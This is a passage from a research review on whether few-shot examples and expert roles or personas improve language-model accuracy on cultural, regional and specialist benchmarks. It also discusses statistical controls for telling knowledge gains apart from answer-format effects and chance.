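|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5% | 62.5% | 60.5% | 58.5% | 66.0% |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Following directions | 66.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 90.0% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Social situations | 77.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
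| Fact checking | 80.5% | 81.5% | 86.5% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Average | 74.5% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

Two hundred examples raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, or 40 more correct answers out of 1,200. Going from 200 to 300 brought no further gain. Five well-chosen examples did at least as well on average as 300 fixed ones, in a much shorter prompt. Only one task, which supplies a passage containing the answer, had lower scores with every prompt that included examples, and the losses were between one and five questions.

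Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best prompts on any task where they could compare the two. They didn't test whether prompts with examples beat prompts without them, so the gains on single tasks are only suggestive.

### What causes the losses?

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations, and the experiments above rule some of them out in particular cases.

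**Distraction in a long prompt** is a plausible explanation for small models given dozens of examples. Llama 3.2 3B began to assign several categories to one requirement, and got much worse beyond 80 examples. Fioravanti and colleagues likewise found that accuracy mostly fell once the prompt had more than 50 examples. But R1 lost accuracy with three examples and Llama 4 Scout with one, and neither prompt was long for these models. The arithmetic results are the best test because they hold the number of examples constant. On the easiest expressions, deepseek-reasoner lost 15 points with ten random examples but almost nothing with ten selected ones. The content of the examples must have mattered more than their number.

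Examples that are easier than the test questions sometimes work better than examples of equal difficulty. On all four harder sets of expressions, deepseek-reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did best with examples from the easiest set. An easy example may show the reversed rule more plainly because it has fewer other steps. Examples with content similar to the test question may also help. In the tests by Krazius and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3% as the pool behind the five retrieved examples grew from 100 to 300. A larger pool is more likely to contain a close match, and the length of the prompt hardly changed. The trend didn't hold on every task, and it is small enough to be partly chance.

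Earlier experiments showed that a model may copy surface patterns in its examples by repeating the most common answer, the last answer or the answer from the most similar example. Dwivedi and Soni's prompts make this more likely because they group examples by topic, so with eight examples, the last few are likely to share a label. To test for copying, researchers could keep the example texts the same, change which answers appear last or most often, and see whether the model's errors change accordingly.

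If the examples show only final answers, a model may imitate their brevity and skip the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's results on question types fit this explanation. Examples lowered its score when it answered directly, but raised the score by 10 points when the prompt also asked for reasoning. In the shootout task, a model that stops counting shot by shot will sometimes name the wrong winner.

But brief examples can't explain the loss of accuracy in the arithmetic study, where every example included its worked steps. Researchers could isolate the effect of brevity by giving a reasoning model the same example questions twice, once with bare answers and once with full solutions, and recording the length of its reasoning and its accuracy. If bare answers shortened the reasoning and accuracy fell only on the shortened responses, that would strongly support this explanation.

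### Which message should hold the examples?

Programmers call the type of a message (system, user, or assistant for the model's own replies) its "role", which is unrelated to role descriptions. An example can go in the system prompt, in the user's message, or in an earlier exchange. In an earlier exchange, the example question is a user message and its answer is the assistant's reply, so the model appears to have answered it already.

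Cui and colleagues wrote their chemistry examples as earlier exchanges in the conversation, while Albright and colleagues put theirs in one block of text, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. People used the single-block format to prompt base models. A chat model given this format has to infer that the first three answers are samples and that only the last question needs a reply.

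This could account for some of the loss in the shootout task, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether it does. Moving a list of rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped Claude Haiku and hurt Gemini Flash, and the placement of examples may matter just as much. Rerunning the shootout questions with the same three examples written as earlier exchanges would show how much of R1's loss came from the format.

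## Do these prompts help only models that already hold the local or domain knowledge?

If the line "You are an expert in Hong Kong culture" raises a model's score on Hong Kong slang, one explanation is that the model had already learned the slang but didn't use it without the prompt. Experiments on regional and specialist knowledge partly support this, since some models hold local knowledge that a plain question doesn't bring out. But some gains probably had other causes, and some models that did well without a role lost accuracy when given one.

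### The latent knowledge hypothesis

Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model has stored but doesn't reliably use with the baseline prompt. The latent knowledge hypothesis is that a prompt that doesn't state a fact the model needs can help only by getting the model to use its latent knowledge. The hypothesis doesn't apply to what a model learns from the prompt itself, such as a new labelling rule shown in demonstrations.

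Suppose three models are tested on the same 100 questions. The first has stored 10 of the answers and uses 5 of them, so a better prompt can bring out at most 5 more. The second has stored 60 and uses 30, which leaves 30 to bring out. The third has stored 95 and uses 93, which leaves only 2. The hypothesis therefore predicts little gain for a model that lacks the knowledge, little for one that already uses it, and the most for a model in between.

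Researchers can't test this prediction with a baseline score alone, because a low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but isn't using it. They need a separate measure of the model's knowledge. The hypothesis differs from Zhuang and colleagues' cognitive alignment hypothesis, which concerns a model's knowledge of the expert rather than of the subject.

### Slang from five Chinese-speaking regions

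*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. People from each region wrote the questions, and linguists checked them. In one question, a speaker remembers ordering a cup of "kicking a ball" in coffee shops as a child. In Malaysia and Singapore, the phrase can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A question can have several right answers, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and no others. Random guessing would succeed less than 7% of the time.

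With the plain question, 11 models averaged 60.9% on the Taiwanese questions and only 31.5% on the Singaporean ones. The researchers tried two other prompts on five of the models. One told the model that it was a linguistic and cultural expert on the region. The other, a structured chain of thought, asked it to work out which region the question came from, explain the local terms in standard Chinese, and then answer. These are the average scores over the five regions, including two rewordings of the expert role:

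| Model | Plain question | Expert role | Role, reworded | Structured reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.6% | 73.8% | 74.1%, 74.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.9% | 71.9% | 69.0%, 70.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.7% | 63.2% | 63.2%, 61.8% | 62.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 48.8% | 51.4% | 52.9%, 50.8% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 34.0% | 34.1%, 33.0% | 29.5% |

The expert role raised accuracy in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region, and structured reasoning raised it in 14. The average gain from the role was 3.9 points for Hong Kong and Malaysia, 3.8 for Singapore, 2.8 for Taiwan and 1.1 for mainland China. The researchers suggest that the role may activate regional knowledge, since regions with lower scores tended to gain more. But they warn that the gains could come from a change in which answers a model tends to choose, from answers that the scoring code can parse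 more easily, or from more attention to the region.

The role prompt names the region, while the plain question doesn't. A model that has learned both meanings of "kicking a ball" still has to select one, and the region's name shows which one applies. This could also explain why scores on the mainland questions rose least, if models default to mainland usage. The role prompt also includes a request for reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from the effects of that request and the region's name.

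GPT-5.1's gain depended on the role's wording. The original role raised its score by 2 points, but one rewording lowered it by almost 1 point. The other four models scored above their baselines with all three versions, although Qwen3-30B's gain was almost zero with one of them.

Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, at 7.6 points, but its low baseline makes the gain hard to interpret. Always answering with each region's most common set of letters would score 20.5%, not far below Llama's 26.4% without the role. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, Llama's score with the role fell from 34.0% to 30.2%. They don't report a shuffled score without the role, but the drop suggests that part of the gain came from the position of the correct options rather than from Llama's knowledge.

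A gain from a low score can be misleading, as an earlier experiment shows. In *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave four models 36 personas and asked whether various customs were acceptable in a given region. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Mistral-7B scored 12.5% without a persona and an average of 35.6% with one. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of Mistral's answers were probably invalid, and the personas probably just made more of them usable. The "engineer" persona did best, slightly ahead of "globetrotter". GPT-4o-mini scored 73.6% without a persona and an average of 1.5 points lower with one.

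### Better evidence of unused knowledge

GPT-5.1's result with structured reasoning is better evidence for the hypothesis than any of the gains from roles. Its score rose by 5.5 points, and by 4.2 and 5.8 points with two rewordings of the prompt. The prompt lists the five possible regions but doesn't identify the right one or define any of the expressions. The region and the meanings must have come from GPT-5.1, so the model already contained knowledge that its answers to the plain questions didn't show.

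Writing out the meaning of a term can't help a model that has the meaning wrong. Qwen3-30B, for example, identified "kopi" as the word for coffee in Singapore and Malaysia, but took "kopi po", a weaker coffee, to be a strong black one, so it rejected the right answer, which described a milder drink. Mistakes like this may be why structured reasoning sharply lowered Ministral's scores on the Malaysian and Singaporean questions.

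The researchers also measured some of this knowledge separately. They asked three models to explain the local terms in each question along with their answers, and had a panel of three other models judge the explanations. The panel's majority verdict agreed with human judgements on 87 of 100 sampled cases. These are the shares of wrongly answered questions for which the model had nevertheless explained the terms correctly:

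| Model | Mainland China | Taiwan | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48.8% | 57.2% | 42.1% | 33.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 50.6% | 59.3% | not given | 40.0% |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 12.7% | 20.6% | 16.6% | 8.1% |

SeaLLMs, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, mostly didn't know the terms, but Qwen3-30B often did. Qwen3-30B got about 38% of the plain questions wrong, so if it understood the terms in even a third of those, it had more than 12 points to gain. The expert role raised its score by 1.5 points. Understanding the terms wouldn't always have been enough, because some questions also require a model to combine several terms or to know how a local institution works. Still, a model can evidently have a lot of unused knowledge and get little help from a role.

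The researchers didn't try the expert role on SeaLLMs or GLM. A comparison with SeaLLMs would have been useful, because the hypothesis predicts that a role would help SeaLLMs even less.

### Ten personas and Igbo culture

In *RegioZH*, the expert role helped all five models on average. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found a much more mixed pattern in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* Their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, has 296 four-option questions about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, on subjects such as food, proverbs and burial customs. They tested models entirely in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo.

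They tested eight models without a persona and with ten. The personas combined five identities, from a teenage boy to a professor, with two Nigerian states, Imo and Ebonyi. These are the results for seven of the models, averaged over the three language conditions (the eighth, GPT-OSS 20B, returned too many empty responses to be informative):

| Model | No persona | Average with a persona | Personas with a significant effect |
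|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.2% | 98.3% | 0 of 10 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 93.3% | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% | 89.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% | 78.6% | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 71.6% | 71.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 70.2% | 10 of 10 |

The hypothesis fits Gemini, which had almost no room to improve. It could also fit Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 96.3% in English but 60.0% and 51.5% in the two conditions with Igbo questions. The personas may have helped Llama use knowledge in Igbo that it could already use in English.

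The result for Llama 3 8B Lite is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model belongs to the same family, has the same number of weights and shows a similar pattern, scoring 96.8% in English and 53.7% and 64.8% in the other two conditions. If the explanation were right, it should also have had unused knowledge to bring out, yet it gained only 0.2 points.

The persona's identity made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 72.6% as a professor, 71.3% as a married man from the rural farming class and 67.8% as a widowed woman. The researchers think that the personas simply pushed it to answer more carefully. The prompt also told the model not to give generalized Nigerian or African answers. About a fifth of the wrong options were broad African stereotypes, so this instruction hinted at which options to avoid.

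### Why did the Africa-trained model lose accuracy?

AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained on African languages, lost between 4.7 and 6.1 points with each of the five identities. The latent knowledge hypothesis predicts that a model with a score of 93.2% will gain little, but not that it will lose points.

AfriqueQwen's high baseline may have made a loss possible, because a prompt that changes answers at random will lower the score of a model that gets most of them right. But something else about AfriqueQwen must have made it change so many right answers, since GPT-4o mini started almost as high and gained 1.6 points, while Llama 3.3 70B had more room to improve and lost 2.9.

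Uzor and colleagues suggest that AfriqueQwen's training suited it to direct questions without a persona. The similar losses with every identity support this, because they suggest that the added text lowered the scores, rather than anything about widows or professors. The loss was also almost confined to Igbo. AfriqueQwen averaged 99.5% in English over the baseline and all ten personas, so the personas can't have lowered its English score by more than about half a point on average. In the two conditions with Igbo questions, they must have lowered its score by an average of about eight points or more.

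This makes a general failure to recall Igbo customs unlikely, though the English questions may have been too easy to reveal a small disruption. AfriqueQwen may have had more trouble following a long persona when it also had to process Igbo. A linguist later found minor phrasing problems in the Igbo instructions, which could have added to the difficulty. Replacing the persona with neutral Igbo text of the same length would show whether the persona itself mattered.

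### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Shallow knowledge may also explain these results. Uzor and colleagues also asked 59 of the questions without answer options and had the models explain the answer in two to four sentences. An Igbo linguist scored the explanations. Across all three language conditions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini's rates were 97.2% and 26.0%, and no other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

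A model can sometimes choose well without knowing the custom. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources, first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. One of the wrong options calls for strictly equal individual portions regardless of family hierarchy. A model that has never seen the proverb could still reject that option because it sounds Western.

However, the scores for explanations may be too low. Only one linguist scored them, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. Gemini, judging the other models, gave GPT-4o mini an average of 0.67 out of 2 for factual accuracy, while the linguist gave it 0.06. The researchers conclude that Gemini was too lenient, but without a second human scorer they can't tell how much of the difference came from the linguist's strictness.

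The persona results support the hypothesis if choosing the right option in English counts as knowing a custom, because Llama 3.1 8B could do that for nearly every custom and had a lot of room to improve in Igbo. But if a model must be able to explain a custom to know it, Llama knew almost none of them, and its gain of 10.4 points contradicts the hypothesis. The linguist scored only explanations written without a persona, so the results don't show whether personas improved the explanations too.

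Gemini's explanations are nevertheless good evidence of latent knowledge. Its average score for factual accuracy was 0.24 out of 2 in English, 0.58 when only the question was in Igbo, and 0.78 when both the question and the instructions were. The Igbo version of a question contains no more facts about the custom than the English version, so asking in Igbo apparently brought out knowledge that Gemini had not used in English. Most of the other models showed no improvement, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy score fell.

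### What "I live in Turkey" brings out

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested an even simpler addition. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", the usual colour of pumpkins in Japan, when the question mentioned the country. The model had stored the local fact, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to make it use that fact.

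To measure this, the researchers wrote questions with two options, one American and one from another country. A typical question is whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They asked each question in the local language, and also in English after a line such as "I live in Russia". The explicit–implicit localization gap is the share of local answers to the English version minus the share to the local-language version.

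The tests covered seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The gap between the two prompts was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for the 8B Aya model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 22 points for Gemma 2 27B compared with 35 for the 9B version, and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B compared with 37 for the 8B version. Because the two prompts also differ in language, part of the gap may reflect a model's weaker grasp of Bengali or Turkish.

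Putting a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the question shrank the gap sharply for every model and language. Neither that word nor "I live in Russia" includes the fact that Sergey is a Russian name, so the model must have learned it in training.

But the added line also settles what the question means. No one can say which name is common "here" without knowing where "here" is. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when it had no cultural context, which seems reasonable. The gain for Gemma 2 9B differed greatly between types of question:

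| Questions | Local answers without the country | Local answers with the country |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 100% |
| Names | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Written by OpenAI's o1 model | 55.7% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 86.0% |

The American results are the best reason to doubt that hidden knowledge explains the whole gap. "I live in the United States" raised Gemma's share of American answers from 59.9% to 89.5%, and the equivalent line for France raised its share of French answers from 59.7% to 89.5%. Gemma surely knows American names and cities well, yet it gained about as much from the American line as from the French one. Much of the gain must therefore have come from being told which country the question was about.

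The researchers also brought out local answers without adding any words to the prompt. They computed the average difference between Gemma's internal activations on questions about names with and without the country. When they added this difference to Gemma's activations on questions about cities, the share of local answers rose from 42.6% to 66.7%. A difference computed from names can't contain facts about cities, so Gemma must already have held the knowledge of which cities belonged to which country.

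One option was always American, so the added difference might only have made Gemma avoid that option. The researchers therefore wrote another set of questions in which every option came from a different culture. On these questions, a version of the difference averaged over several other countries still increased the share of local answers.

When models were asked to write stories, naming the country in the prompt made the stories more alike, and a model acting as judge rated them as more stereotyped. A prompt that makes the local answer more likely on a benchmark can therefore make open-ended writing worse.

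### Questions that already name the culture

If the line about the country helps mainly by making clear which culture is meant, it should help little on questions that already name the culture. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026), a study of Indian culture, fits this prediction. It compared six models built for Indian languages with six general ones on 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States from CulturalBench. One question is which god people worship as a monkey "in Hindu culture", with Hanuman among the four options.

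The models scored an average of 16.1 points lower on the Indian questions than on the American ones. Telling them to answer as an average person in the country narrowed the gap to 14.4 points, and translating the questions into Hindi narrowed it to 14.0. Both changes lowered accuracy on both sets of questions, and the gap narrowed because accuracy fell more on the American ones. The researchers conclude that the prompts did not bring out hidden knowledge of India.

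This doesn't contradict Veselovsky and colleagues' results, because a question about Hindu culture already makes the country clear. It does suggest that these two prompts could bring out little knowledge that the models weren't already using. But an "average person" isn't an expert, and earlier experiments showed that a modest role can keep a model from using knowledge it has. A role such as "expert in Indian religion" might have worked better.

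Regional training didn't reliably add the missing knowledge either. This table compares four Indian models with the general models they grew out of, by accuracy before and after the regional training:

| Indian model | General model | Indian questions | American questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
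| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral 3.1 24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

The researchers asked each question 120 times, which makes even small changes statistically significant. But one Indian question counts for 2.2 points, so Aryabhatta's gain could come from little more than one question. The table does show that developers' claims about a model's region are a poor guide to what it knows, so anyone testing the hypothesis can't assume that an "Indian" or "African" model is the one with local knowledge.

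### Specialist knowledge and demonstrations

The hypothesis should also apply to demonstrations that teach no rule applicable to the test question. A solved question about one clause of patent law doesn't reveal what another clause says. *IPBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of knowledge with 10,374 questions on intellectual property in the United States and mainland China. The tasks include recalling legal terms, calculating compensation and deciding who owns the rights to an invention.

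The researchers compared prompts with zero, one, two and three examples. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B generally improved as the number of examples rose, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.6%, Qwen2.5-7B 68.0%, Gemma 2 9B 64.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 61.7%. Llama had the lowest score and was the only model that did not benefit, as the hypothesis would predict if it lacked the knowledge.

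This is weak support because it comes from only four models. Llama's score wasn't much lower than Gemma's, and it got 90.4% right on legal terms without any examples. Llama also responds unpredictably to examples in general, as Dwivedi and Soni's test on news topics showed. Wang and colleagues conclude only that models respond differently and that examples may be a poor way to supply domain knowledge.

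The patent classification task would be a more demanding test, because a model can't guess a detailed code from a list of options. GPT-4o-mini named the right broad section for 80.5% of patents but the exact international code for only 1.0%. It seems to lack knowledge of the detailed codes, so if the hypothesis is right, unrelated examples should do little for its exact matches. They might still help with the broad section, which the model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong.

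Examples might also work as cues. A few questions about film characters could make a model more likely to use its knowledge of films, even if none of them mentions the character in the test question. *RoleEval* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark suited to testing this idea. It has 6,000 questions about 300 real people and fictional characters, which models answer after seeing either no examples or five. Despite its name, it doesn't involve role descriptions. In a sample prompt, a solved question about Donald Trump's business deals comes before one about Leonardo da Vinci's manuscripts.

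If such examples raise the score, they must have conveyed the format, signalled that the questions are about celebrities, or changed which letters the model chooses more often. The benchmark can help separate format from knowledge because 200 of its characters are known internationally and 100 mainly in China, while the questions look the same for both groups. GPT-4 did best on the international characters, and Chinese models did best on those known mainly in China. A model's gain shouldn't depend on which group it has more knowledge about if examples help only with format, but it should be larger for characters whose details the model has stored but doesn't always retrieve if examples cue that knowledge.

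### Measuring the knowledge first

A direct test of the hypothesis would measure what a model knows before measuring what a prompt adds. Researchers could ask each question many times without answer options, naming the region or field clearly, and have several human experts grade the answers. They could then sort the questions by whether the model always, sometimes or never gets them right, and ask the multiple-choice versions with and without an expert role. The gain should come almost entirely from the questions the model sometimes gets right.

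Parts of this design already exist. CAB-Igbo has an open-ended version of every question, and *RegioZH* includes judged explanations of local terms. The NormAd benchmark of social customs, which Agarwal and colleagues also used, can supply another part. One of its questions is whether a guest in India behaved acceptably by eating with her left hand, and a second version states the custom. If a model fails the first version and passes the second, it can apply the fact but either lacks it or didn't recall it. If an expert role then lets it pass the first version, it probably already had the fact.

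Researchers would need to compare the expert role with neutral text of the same length, because almost any extra sentence will change some of the answers that a model only sometimes gets right. They would also need to rerun the baseline after sorting the questions, because some questions would land in the "never right" group by bad luck and improve on a second attempt even without the role.

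## How can one tell whether a gain came from knowledge, answer format or chance?

When a role description raises a model's score from 60% to 64%, the score alone doesn't show why. The model may have retrieved facts that it had stored but wasn't using, it may have written more answers in a form that the scoring code could read, or the wording may have happened to suit those particular questions.

### A simple model of accuracy

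This formula is an illustration, not an experimental finding:

$$\text{accuracy} = v\,[Kr + (1-Kr)\,g].$$

Here $K$ is the share of questions whose answers the model has stored, and $r$ is the share of those answers it retrieves with a given prompt. When it retrieves nothing, it guesses correctly at rate $g$. Finally, $v$ is the share of responses that are valid, meaning that the scoring code can find an answer in them.

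Suppose every response is valid and the questions have four options, so $v = 1$ and $g = 0.25$. A model with $K = 0.8$ and $r = 0.7$ scores 67%. If a prompt raises $r$ to 0.8, the score rises by 6 points to 73%. The same increase in $r$ adds only 2.3 points for a model with $K = 0.3$, because that model has less knowledge to retrieve.

But the weaker model can still gain a lot by giving more valid responses. If $K = 0.3$, $r = 0.7$ and only 80% of its responses are valid, it scores 32.6%. A prompt that makes every response valid adds 8.2 points without changing the model's knowledge or retrieval.

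Latent knowledge is $K(1-r)$. With $v = 1$, the score would rise by $K(1-r)(1-g)$ if the model used all of it, so latent knowledge alone cannot explain a gain of more than 18 points for the stronger model or about 7 for the weaker one.

The formula assumes that a retrieved answer always leads to the right option and that the model guesses equally well on all other questions. It also assumes that invalid responses count as wrong and are equally common whether or not the model retrieves the answer. Real models violate all these assumptions to some degree. For example, a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and one that has learned a falsehood may do worse than chance.

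### When there is no answer to score

A low $v$ distorted the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. In the CAB-Igbo experiment, Uzor and colleagues limited it to 300 tokens per multiple-choice response, including its reasoning. The reasoning often used up the limit, and 11,826 of its 19,536 responses (60.5%) were empty. The model was right on 97.0% of the questions it answered, but its overall accuracy was only about 38%.

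The 97.0% probably overstates the model's knowledge. Nearly two-thirds of its right answers came from the English version of the test, which made up a third of the questions, and the model may also have finished reasoning more often on easy questions. So $v$ wasn't independent of knowledge here.

The empty responses also make the model's persona result impossible to interpret. Its accuracy fell from 45.9% without a persona to 37.4% with one. If it was right on 97% of the questions it answered in both cases, the whole drop could have come from answering fewer questions, about 39% of them instead of 47%.

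The larger GPT-OSS 120B had the same problem, with 5,640 empty responses. Uzor and colleagues repeated those questions with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and every new response contained a valid letter. They couldn't do the same for the 20B model because the service they used no longer offered it.

Token limits have cut off responses in other studies too. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of environmental decisions, they left about 95% of two reasoning models' responses without a readable choice. When the researchers let the models finish reasoning before asking for the choice in a fixed structure, 96% to 100% of responses were usable. *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese financial benchmark, found that responses were still cut off in current open-weight models such as Mistral Large 4 and GLM 5.3 Flash. Raising the limit doesn't always solve the problem. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where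 Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a model that kept reasoning until it reached the new limit as well.

Researchers also disagree about how to count invalid responses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves them out of the score, which hardly matters because 99.9% of its responses were valid. *Seeking in Space* (2026) counts cut-off responses as wrong, but excludes a model's result from the ranking if more than 15% of its responses were cut off. *A, B, C, or Stable?* reports accuracy both over all questions and over only those with a usable answer. Reporting both accuracies for each prompt seems best, because a role or demonstration that changes the length of a response can change $v$.

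When the scoring code misreads an answer, the error is harder to notice than an empty response. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.8% on AQuA's algebra problems in the role of a comedian but only 20.1% in the role of a poet. A difference in algebra ability seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The scoring code may have mistaken the capital "A" at the start of a line of verse for an answer.

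Demonstrations can raise $v$ by showing what a valid answer looks like. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) divides the gain from demonstrations into three parts: choosing from the allowed labels, writing the label in the expected form, and telling the labels apart better. The first two parts accounted for much of the improvement in all the models and tasks. On news topics and question types, which have several labels each, keeping to the allowed labels contributed more than the other two parts combined. In many cases the demonstrations made the models worse at telling the labels apart, but the gain in valid answers hid this.

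### Could the change be luck?

Even if every response is valid, almost any rewording will change some answers. To judge whether a gain or loss is more than chance, researchers can compare the two prompts question by question. McNemar's test does this by counting only the questions the model answered correctly with one prompt but not the other.

Here is an invented example with 888 items, the number in each of Uzor and colleagues' persona comparisons. Suppose a role turns 70 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 30/888, or 3.4 points. If the role made no difference, each of the 110 changes would be equally likely to go either way. With $b$ answers turning wrong and $c$ turning right, the test statistic is

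$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|70-40|-1)^2}{70+40} = \frac{841}{110} \approx 7.65.$$

The 1 subtracted in the numerator is a small correction that makes false positives less likely. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 7.65 or more would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000.

The total number of changed answers matters as well as the net loss. If 240 answers had turned wrong and 210 right, accuracy would have fallen by the same 3.4 points, but the statistic would be only 1.87. With that many changes, chance could easily produce a difference of 30.

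A test that ignores the pairing can miss a real effect. If accuracy in the first example fell from 80% to 76.6%, treating the two percentages as results from separate sets of questions would give a probability of about 8%, which isn't significant. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts for classifying documents, calls such a test both invalid for this design and less powerful.

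When only a few answers change, researchers can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce a result at least as uneven. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method tested on 20 problems fixes eight failures and breaks one success. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time. The 35-point gain is therefore only just significant, because only nine results changed.

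Small effects are also harder to detect on benchmarks with fewer questions. The document study could measure differences between prompts to within about 0.35 points on its set of 38,377 documents, but only to within 1.2 to 2.4 points on its set of 1,001. Many of the gains reported for expert roles are smaller than that, and many benchmarks have fewer than 1,001 questions.

Even if no persona had any effect, about four of Uzor and colleagues' 80 comparisons of a persona with the baseline would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A common remedy is Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the 80 probabilities with 0.05/80, the next with 0.05/79, and so on until one fails. The smallest probability would need a test statistic of about 11.7 to pass, so the 7.65 in the example would fail. Uzor and colleagues made no such correction, but their statistics for AfriqueQwen 14B and Llama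 3.1 8B were all above 20.

Their test also treats the three language versions of each question as independent items. If the answers to the same questions tend to change in all three languages, the results are less certain than they look.

A significant result still doesn't show what caused the change. All ten personas significantly lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy, but most of the responses in those results were empty.

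### The best of many prompts

If researchers try many roles and report only the best one, luck will favour it. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 points. If ten equally good prompts each had an independent score, the best would on average be between 6 and 7 points above 75%.

Different prompts' scores on the same 100 questions aren't independent, because some questions are easy or hard with any prompt. Suppose the model always gets 65 right and 15 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its average is still 75%, but the best of ten prompts now scores about 3.4 points higher. That is less than before, but as large as many gains people attribute to expertise.

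*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports the best AQuA score from 24 combinations of role and placement for each of three smaller OpenAI models. If 24 equally good prompts had independent scores on 254 questions, the best would score 5 or 6 points above their average by chance. The gains over the better baseline were 9.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, 2.0 for GPT-4.1-nano and 1.2 for GPT-4.1-mini. Choosing the best of 24 scores could therefore explain the gains for the two GPT-4.1 models, but probably not all of the gain for GPT-4o-mini.

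Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose a fairer comparison for models that score close to guessing. If researchers report the best of $t$ prompts, they should compare it with the best of $t$ random guessers. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ questions right. The probability that all $t$ guessers do so is $F(k)^t$, so the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

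$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\,\big[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\big].$$

On 100 questions with two options each, a random guesser is expected to score 50%, but the best of ten is expected to score 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, the best score would be expected to reach 57.5% only among more than 10,000 guessers.

Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 sets of demonstrations per task on six models with about 7 billion weights. The best set beat ordinary random guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it didn't beat the best of several random guessers. About a fifth of the apparent successes may therefore have been luck.

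A random-guessing baseline shows whether a model does better than chance, but not whether a role improves a model that already scores 75%. To test that, researchers can choose the role on one set of questions and measure its gain on another, so that the selection can't inflate the score.

### Controls for format and knowledge

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, researchers can change one part of the experiment at a time to find out what produced the gain. The table lists controls for this.

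| Control | Result that would support knowledge as the cause | Explanation it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant role of equal length | A smaller gain than from the expert role | Any extra text helps |
| A format instruction alone | A smaller gain than from the full prompt | Answers were only easier to read |
| Demonstrations from another field | A smaller gain than from relevant ones | Any solved questions would do |
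| Open-ended versions of the questions | The gain remains | The model only got better at eliminating options |
| Shuffled options | The gain remains in every order | The prompt only changed which letters the model prefers |
| Repeated sampling without the role or demonstrations | Some of the responses are right | The model lacked the answer |
| The fact supplied in the prompt | The role or demonstrations no longer help | They only improved reasoning or format |
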